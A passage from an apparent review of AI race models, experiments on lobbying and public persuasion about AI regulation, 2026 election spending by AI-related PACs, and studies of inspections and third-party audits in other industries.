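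*Racing to the precipice*, which presents the older model, reports the opposite effect, that danger can increase when teams know more about each other. The two results are compatible. If teams choose only once, knowing a rival's strength tells a team how much safety it must give up to win. But if firms can keep responding to one another, the same knowledge lets them catch cheating early, which makes it less attractive.

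The newer model's weakest assumption is that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. Real executives disagree widely about how dangerous their work is. If one firm thinks the hazard is below the lower boundary, it has no reason to pace, whatever the other firm believes.

### Shared ruin and private liability

For Fudenberg and Koh, more danger encourages restraint. The finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two actors decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I* and succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the first actor takes a prize worth *V* and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both suffer a loss of *D*. So

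payoff from going first = pV − (1 − p)D − I

payoff from going second = −(1 − p)D.

An actor goes first when the first line is larger than the second. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is in both lines and cancels, so the condition reduces to pV > I.

Suppose deployment has a 50 per cent chance of success and a cost of 10, and a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each actor. Each actor then wants to deploy once the prize exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". In this range, an actor deploys at an expected loss because it would be even worse off if the other deployed first. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 1,000, the upper figure rises to 1,020, while the lower one stays at 20.

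A liability that only the deploying actor pays doesn't cancel out. In the same example, a liability of 200 for failure raises the point of deployment from 20 to 220, where the expected gains cover both actors' combined losses. This gives Tan's rule that private liability should equal twice each actor's loss. Sharing the prize could have the same effect, but the actor in second place would need about 45 per cent of it.

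No court could collect a liability payment after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan's equation is less strict, because developers pay only if the AI fails. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, so the rule suits large disasters that society would survive. Smaller deposits would still delay deployment somewhat. The model does not establish whether liability changes what real companies do.

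The cancellation assumes that actors are fully replaceable, so that if one holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead that waiting cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 40 per cent, perhaps because safety research has more time. The prize at which an actor deploys is then 40 when the catastrophe causes a loss of 100, and 220 when the loss is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe now deters deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint reduces the danger, which is why they find that a higher hazard favours pacing. The disagreement is therefore about whether a company that holds back makes catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it.

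In Tan's model, an actor that thinks it is safer than its rival also has an extra incentive to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose the actor puts its own chance of success at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the actor's expected loss. That equals the whole cost of deployment, so the actor will deploy for any prize, however small. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe. People who work at or advise the more careful companies may therefore make them go faster if they convince executives that AI could be disastrous but leave them sure that they are safer than everyone else.

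### The White House Accord in a race model

None of these models estimates how large the effects are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to do so for three companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. In the main scenario, racing companies use half, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that served their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent.

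Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay must lower the accumulated hazard before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough to make up for receiving profits later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which triples the figure to 0.75 per cent. The contest for commercial leadership adds another 7.5 percentage points. A racing company therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by about 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

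Gan didn't measure the strength of the contest, which looks like the dominant cause of the extra risk. Gan set that strength at whatever level would make companies spend half their computing power on research, so anything else that hurries them, such as impatient investors or executives who think the risk is much lower, would count as part of the contest. The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the companies already count all the hazard they add closes only 39 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, those figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

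Gan then applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work. To estimate how much, Gan raises the share of computing power that every company in the model uses for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent.

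| Case in Gan's main scenario | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One company almost stops | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety and keep racing | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The companies use part of the extra safety to race harder, yet the risk still falls by 21 points, slightly more than when one company almost stops its research. So an agreement that doesn't limit speed could still reduce the risk considerably, provided it caused a fivefold increase in safety research, though the Accord doesn't require any particular amount.

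The 6 per cent figure comes from a rule that almost halts capability research at every company for years. A shared rule that allows at most a year's delay still leaves a 47 per cent risk, which is much closer to the risk under the weaker measures.

One company's restraint also helps in Gan's model, whereas in the 2013 model it could be ruinous. Each of Gan's three companies contributes a third of the danger, so the total falls when one slows down. Being ahead matters less too, since a company with a year's lead over two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize. This scenario looks closer to the present market, and in it a company that almost stops by itself achieves 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

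Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the figures illustrative, so the risks are not forecasts. The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race. The ranking of the policies deserves more attention than the percentages, though it could also change under other assumptions.

### Safety that customers pay for

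All these models treat safety mainly as something that slows a company down, but customers pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary failures, such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The businesses bear the cost of its mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer model. They can also do additional safety training themselves.

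Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. But the provider may invest too little, because it must bargain over fees and so receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that safety training costing $10 million would save the agencies $15 million, and that bargaining gives the provider 60 per cent of the saving. The provider would receive only $9 million, so it would not do the training, even though the provider and the agencies together would gain $5 million.

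A minimum standard for the provider can correct this. The agencies may cut their own safety work in response, but Tsoy finds that total investment does not fall. A very strict standard could make the business unprofitable and drive the provider out of the market.

This weakens the argument that commercial pressure would have improved safety practice just as quickly without advocates, because the developer may do too little about a harm even when its paying customers suffer it.

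### People and language models in a race game

The models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar position. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and unsafe moved them one and a half. The payoffs for the round also favoured unsafe:

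| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival chooses safe | Payoff if the rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied. But a winner who had chosen the unsafe option might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

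In one nine-round game, a player can gain by being slightly less careful than the rival. If both players always choose safe, each earns 59. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is set at 90 per cent, a single unsafe choice carries only a 10 per cent risk, so the player's expected payoff rises to about 99. Choosing unsafe in every round against a safe opponent would reduce it to about 12.

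In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and found that people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The experiment's main predictions failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those with 60 per cent, and players' general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose the unsafe option somewhat more often than the others, though one figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

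Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. In one of their main regressions, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Unsafe behaviour by one competitor may therefore spread to another, which is consistent with the race models.

The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression that averaged over what the players had just done, the estimate was weakly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han label all of these findings exploratory because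 they looked for them only after the planned tests had failed.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human figure. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

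The effect of a player's position in the race also differed between models. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 33 per cent of rounds when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the prompt gave it a risk-seeking character, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading than when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its position.

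The models may not have understood the race. When Pham and colleagues questioned another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37 per cent of those about the current state of the game. Relabelling the two choices without changing the rules could also change how it played. Most of the seven models in the main comparison were also small and cheap, so their play is weak evidence of how the strongest models would act, and even weaker evidence of how the people who run AI companies would.

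The human results don't transfer easily to those people either. An online volunteer playing for a small sum has no engineers who might resign, no regulator, and no reputation to protect after the game. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas the catastrophes in the race models hurt everyone. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. The experiment also didn't test a shared minimum safety standard, an inspector or an agreement to slow down. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to later versions, which would at least show whether these measures stop players copying each other's unsafe choices.

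## Experiments and surveys on persuading the public and officials

A minimum safety standard that binds every competitor usually has to come from officials. Advocates have three main ways to influence them: constituents can contact them, experts can brief them, and donors can give money. Researchers have run randomised experiments on all three, mostly with bills unrelated to AI that few voters had heard of.

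### Calls, briefings and donors

In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a law that would make public schools adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, describes an experiment he and Rick Cole ran as part of the campaign. They randomly chose which state legislators would get calls, with a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls each. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, and connected those who agreed directly to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned to get none.

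The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough. If so, the threshold in the letter-writing example is very low here, and the first few calls have nearly all the effect. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, and as *Writing Your Representatives* points out, the experiment was too small to distinguish the effect of 22 calls from that of 65. The same essay cites Bergan's earlier experiment in New Hampshire, where about three messages per legislator raised support by 20 points. Effects this large in small experiments often shrink in replications.

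Extra votes also change the law only when the count is close. Michigan's lower house has 110 members, so a 12-point effect on all of them would add about 13 votes. A bill that would otherwise get 45 votes would pass with 58, but one with 30 would still fail and one with 70 would have passed anyway. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues. AI regulation is well publicised in late 2026, so the Michigan figure is probably too high for it.

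Informing mayors about research changed policy in some Brazilian municipalities. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a national convention. They invited 881 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 per cent of municipalities in the control group were using such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation itself raised the chance by only about 4 points (0.38 × 10).

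In a companion experiment with 764 municipal officials, some learned the result of a trial of an early-childhood programme. On average, these officials moved their estimates towards the result, and they gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

Reminder letters are close to an ideal case for persuasion by evidence. They cost little, bring in revenue and have no industry lobbying against them, and a mayor can order them without winning a vote. A researcher who briefs a senator on embedded evaluators has to compete with company lobbyists, and the senator then has to persuade colleagues. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well.

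The results in American legislatures are much less encouraging. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two states and found no effect from the lobbyists' information in any of them. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in person about pending bills, while a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information. Legislators cosponsored 16 per cent of the bills in the control group, 14 per cent after the campaigner's briefing and 27 per cent after the staffer's. By chance, the staffer had been assigned more of the popular bills, and after adjusting for that, his briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points.

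The other three experiments are weaker tests. Lobbyists emailed legislators asking them to post supportive tweets, and almost none did in any group.

The contrast between the campaigner and the staffer suggests that officials weigh who is speaking. In Brazil, the invitation also came from a nonpartisan confederation that serves the municipalities. Camp and colleagues mention an experiment by Grose and others in which a lobbyist changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting the staff in the capitol building. A government scientist may therefore persuade a legislator with facts that would not be persuasive from a campaign group.

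Political donations help people get meetings with congressional offices. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members. All the members had donated to political campaigns, but each email randomly described them as either "local campaign donors" or "local constituents".

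| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were hardly more likely to get a meeting, but the people they met were more senior. A chief of staff or member of Congress agreed to meet in eight of the 64 donor offices and three of the other 127. These counts are small, but chance would rarely produce a gap that wide (p = 0.006). The gap for members of Congress alone is less certain (p = 0.07).

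The meetings had no visible effect on the bill. Nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, which is too few to reveal much either way. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The two results are compatible, because answering such a request is a legal duty, whereas a meeting takes a senior official's time.

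### Why most lobbying changes nothing

Each of these experiments measures a single step, such as a vote or a meeting. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed whole campaigns. They drew a random sample of Washington lobbying organisations, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of clinical social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and tracked every issue for four years. Their sample therefore includes failed campaigns, which studies of famous victories leave out.

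Policy had not changed at all on nearly seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four years.

The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 per cent. In their synopsis of the book, Baumgartner and colleagues say that resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. They argue that if money bought policy, the richer side would win at least 60 per cent of the time. But the comparison of lobbying budgets covers only 64 issues. If the richer side did win 60 per cent of the time, a sample of that size would still show 52 per cent or less about one time in ten. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a dominant role for money than against a modest one.

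Money can also matter in ways these percentages don't measure. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so they win and lose together. When one side starts spending, its opponents often do too. Existing policy reflects past lobbying, and some issues never come up because nobody with influence wants them to.

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes telephone companies' failed campaign to get Congress to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on phone bills, first imposed in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. The companies had money, a former White House counsel as their lobbyist, consumer groups as allies and no organised opponents. In May 2000 the House passed the repeal bill with only two votes against. The Senate had other priorities and never got to it, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have covered the lost revenue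 was gone. Six years later, courts ruled that the tax couldn't apply to long-distance calls as companies then billed them, which gave the campaigners much of what they wanted.

When policy did change over the four years, significant changes outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one. A likely reason is that a legislature's attention is hard to get and many people can block a bill, so pressure builds for years without effect. Once officials turn to the issue, they deal with much of the accumulated demand at once.

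Small average effects are compatible with rare large changes. If 100 campaigns for different major laws each raise the chance of success from 10 to 13 per cent, about 13 of the laws will pass, including about ten that would have passed anyway. The average effect is only three percentage points, but it amounts to about three additional major laws, which could not be identified from the results alone. A study of a single campaign would most likely find no effect, and a history of only the successful campaigns would overstate how many laws passed because of them.

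These numbers are invented, and Baumgartner and colleagues did not estimate how many changes the lobbyists caused. They found that government officials, above all the president, were important sources of change. Among the allies they counted, mid-level officials, such as committee chairs and senior agency officials, were most consistently associated with winning. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a working paper on votes in Congress, also estimates modest effects of lobbying and finds that it often reinforces the opinions of a legislator's district.

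In AI safety, the advantage of existing policy helps companies that want no binding federal duties, because they only have to stop bills, while their critics have to pass one. If the critics succeed, the new law would be hard to repeal for the same reason. The delay is harder to accept, because lobbying went on for at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues, and an AI law that took that long would arrive several generations of models late.

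### Which AI harms move people to act

Advocates also try to reach officials through the public, but disagree about which dangers to stress. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the lab measured how willing they were to act. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

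The scores rank the harms but are not percentages of people, so a harm that scores 14 may still move some readers a good deal. Signing a petition at the end of an online survey takes much less effort than going to a meeting or phoning a legislator weeks later. The March trial covered only Britain, and attitudes may differ in the United States, where most of the frontier companies are based. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for this kind of research, included plans for experiments in both countries.

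In an earlier message test with 1,063 respondents, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), existential risk also came last, in every demographic group. Jobs and children came first, whereas jobs did only moderately well in the British trial. The low rank of extinction is therefore better supported than any claim about which harm works best.

Campaigners can still mention catastrophe, though. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans recorded their reactions to messages on a dial. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with both men and women in both political groups. The story began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the break-in at Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes. Focus groups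 are small and have no control group, so the story is promising but its effect hasn't been measured. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

A harm that mobilises people may still lead to the wrong rule for AI safety. Residents who fight a data centre over water and electricity can stop its construction without changing how the company tests its models. People who favour starting from everyday harms reply that a law can be extended later. Britain's Online Safety Act owed much to the campaign over children's deaths, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But this is one case, and it mostly concerns what users see, which is quite different from how a company secures an unreleased model.

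Officials may also respond to different arguments than the public does. ControlAI, a campaign group, got more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures while talking mainly about catastrophe. The campaign had no control group, so nobody knows how many of them already agreed. Still, the result is a reason not to use tests of what makes the public sign petitions to choose the message for a private briefing.

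### Why concern in polls is weak evidence

Large majorities tell pollsters they want AI regulated. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. *Great public expectations*, a Global Government Forum article, describes a 2024 survey in which 72 per cent of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten points from 2022–23. It criticises the British government for losing interest in regulation just as public demand for it peaked.

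Supporting AI regulation in a poll requires no commitment, and most people vote on other issues. Suppose 80 per cent of a district's voters want AI regulation, but only 2 per cent would change their vote over it. A candidate who opposes regulation risks losing 2 per cent of the vote, and might accept that for a donor's support. Pollsters seldom ask whether people would change their vote, though this matters more to a politician. People who agree that AI should be regulated also disagree about what the law should do. The 80 per cent includes people who want age limits for chatbots, people who want compensation for artists and people who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, and no bill would satisfy all of them.

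People's behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, a survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, 42 per cent said they deliberately limited how much AI they used. Their main reasons were privacy and security. A company could address those worries with better data protection without changing its tests for dangerous capabilities.

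Policies that a strong majority supports often fail to become law. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on nearly 1,800 policy questions with what the US government did, and found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect. But average and affluent citizens agree on many of these questions, which makes their influence hard to separate, and most of the questions were never prominent. Politicians have more reason to fear the public when an issue is in the news. Mass opinion therefore probably matters most on well-known bills, while one person's call probably matters most on an obscure bill that the legislator has heard about from nobody else.

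### Money in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 US congressional elections, industry donors put large sums into opposing AI regulation that the public wanted. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may spend without limit on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

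*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that the group was in trouble by mid-October 2026 and had no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and an aide to Conway said that Conway regretted giving. The group had spent $28.4 million and, with its affiliates, had just over $20 million left. Together, these sums are about half of what it was supposed to have at the start, so some of the original money was probably only promised.

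Leading the Future spent $8.2 million, more than a quarter of its total, opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had criticised OpenAI's lobbying against mandatory audits. Bores lost his primary for a seat in Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group could count Bores's defeat as a success, but the spending achieved very little if the aim was to elect a representative who would vote against such rules.

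It isn't clear that the money defeated Bores. Lasher might have won on his own record and support, and the large attack by AI investors may have brought Bores some sympathy and publicity. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to know how Bores stood with voters before the advertisements began and how similar candidates did without them. With only one such race, any estimate would be very unreliable.

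Win rates across many races would mislead too, because political groups choose whom to support. Most of the $4.65 million that Leading the Future spent in its last reported month went to races that were not competitive, so it could claim many victories in November that its money did not cause. The same caution applies to its opponents. Public First, a safety group backed by Anthropic, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian who had championed AI safety for years. If a candidate like that wins, his name and record will probably have mattered at least as much as the late money.

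Hashim and Irwin argue that Leading the Future misjudged the voters, and that no amount of money could overcome their wish for regulation. They also describe a safety coalition willing to outspend Leading the Future, listing recent sums of $3 million from Public First, $4 million from a new group called Tomorrow Together and $1.2 million from Guardrails Alliance. Together these equal what Leading the Future spent against Bores alone, so they don't show that the safety side had more money overall. Hashim and Irwin are also not quite neutral, since they write for *Transformer*, whose reporting apparently helped provoke the protests at OpenAI.

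Still, some of their evidence suggests that public opinion limited what the money could do. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a cosponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, though it was founded to discourage regulation. In the race where it opposed Bores, the winner also wanted regulation. When both leading candidates take the popular position, the election result can't show the effect public opinion has already had. The group's money also drew rival money into the contest, much as Baumgartner and colleagues had found on other issues.

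The attack on Bores may have mainly affected politicians outside the race. A state legislator who saw a colleague face $8.2 million in hostile spending might decide to leave AI bills to others. Election results would not show this benefit to the funders.

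## Studies of inspections, audits and voluntary programmes in other industries

Advocates might win a law that sends inspectors into AI companies and still change little, because companies can tidy up before a visit, hire a lenient auditor or treat fines as a cost of business. Factories and chemical plants have been subject to inspections, audits and voluntary codes for decades. Their injuries and pollution are common enough to count, so researchers can measure which of these change what firms do.

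### Random inspections

Most safety inspections follow an accident or a complaint, which makes their effects hard to judge. The inspected firms were already more dangerous than others. Their injuries also tend to fall afterwards even if the inspection achieves nothing, because two exceptionally bad years seldom come in a row. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect, which let researchers avoid both problems.

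Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 that had not been inspected. Each control firm came from the same industry and region, and where several qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in number of employees. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

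The researchers counted insurance claims instead of using the injury logs that employers keep for the agency. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the firm to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace is no more dangerous. In the late 1980s the federal agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. An AI regulator that judged its inspections by the number of incidents companies report could similarly mistake better reporting for worse safety.

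The inspections did no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the controls. The estimated effect on employment was a rise of 2.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to +5.8), so large job losses are unlikely. The interval for sales was wider, at −8.4 to +8.8 per cent, so a fall of several per cent remains possible.

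Levine estimates that each inspection saved the employer and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Most of that comes from avoiding indirect costs, such as lost production. He took the figures for these from an insurer's survey of executives, so the total is very rough, but the direct savings alone come to about $33,000. If precautions were that cheap and useful, firms had been neglecting them against their own interest, which suggests that commercial pressure would not have improved safety as fast.

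The study falls somewhat short of a true experiment. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its firms, so they had to build the control group by matching. Inspectors could also skip some firms on the list. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate in a review with the same title as the study.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used lotteries to choose which of 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, reports a smaller effect. Workplaces picked by lottery had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors visited only about 80 per cent of those workplaces, so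 an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that an inspection in the same programme prevented 9 per cent of serious injuries, or 2.4 over five years. This estimate covers a longer period than the 3 per cent estimate and corrects for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected in a later year, which would otherwise make inspections look less effective than they are. The 3 per cent estimate is the stricter test, because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance, but it is probably too low. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it paid between $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury prevented.

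Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted inspections would reduce injuries the most. Sending them where the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented almost as many.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Unlike a state inspector, an auditor usually works for the firm under audit. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant hires and pays. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors often can't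 have taken all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose about half of 473 plants and worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit system for them.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
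| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | Almost none | A second team repeats 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the worst quarter |

Under the usual system, 29 per cent of readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported pollution within the legal limit and a second team found it above. The reform cut the rate of false passes by 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so incentives explain the false reports better than incompetence does.

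Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is because only the worst offenders had much to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent when a plant polluted at more than ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group also made the average effect larger. Capping the highest readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

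The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. The accuracy bonus probably had an effect of its own, because reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. Tentative estimates put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, so it seems to have been worth the cost. But it ran for only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the teams that checked them.

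Adding inspections alone achieved much less. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, describe a companion experiment that doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had been using its own judgement to choose plants, visiting half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The random visits went to ordinary plants, where inspectors were less likely to find the extreme pollution that brought serious penalties. In a simulation based on the results, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

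The results of the two Gujarat experiments are consistent, because honest audits gave the regulator better information about the plants it was willing to punish, while the extra inspections mostly reached plants it would have let off with a letter or a citation. Random inspections worked better in California, perhaps because inspectors there could make firms correct less serious faults.

### Publicity after a violation

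In 2009 the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Its director called this "regulation by shaming". In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to test whether the releases changed other firms' behaviour.

A firm with a penalty of $41,000 is much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but only the first is likely to appear in the local newspaper. If the first firm's neighbours then improve more than the second's, the press release is the probable cause. This method, a regression discontinuity, fails if firms or inspectors can push a penalty to one side of the cutoff. But OSHA had not announced the cutoff, and an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), found no unusual cluster of penalties just below it.

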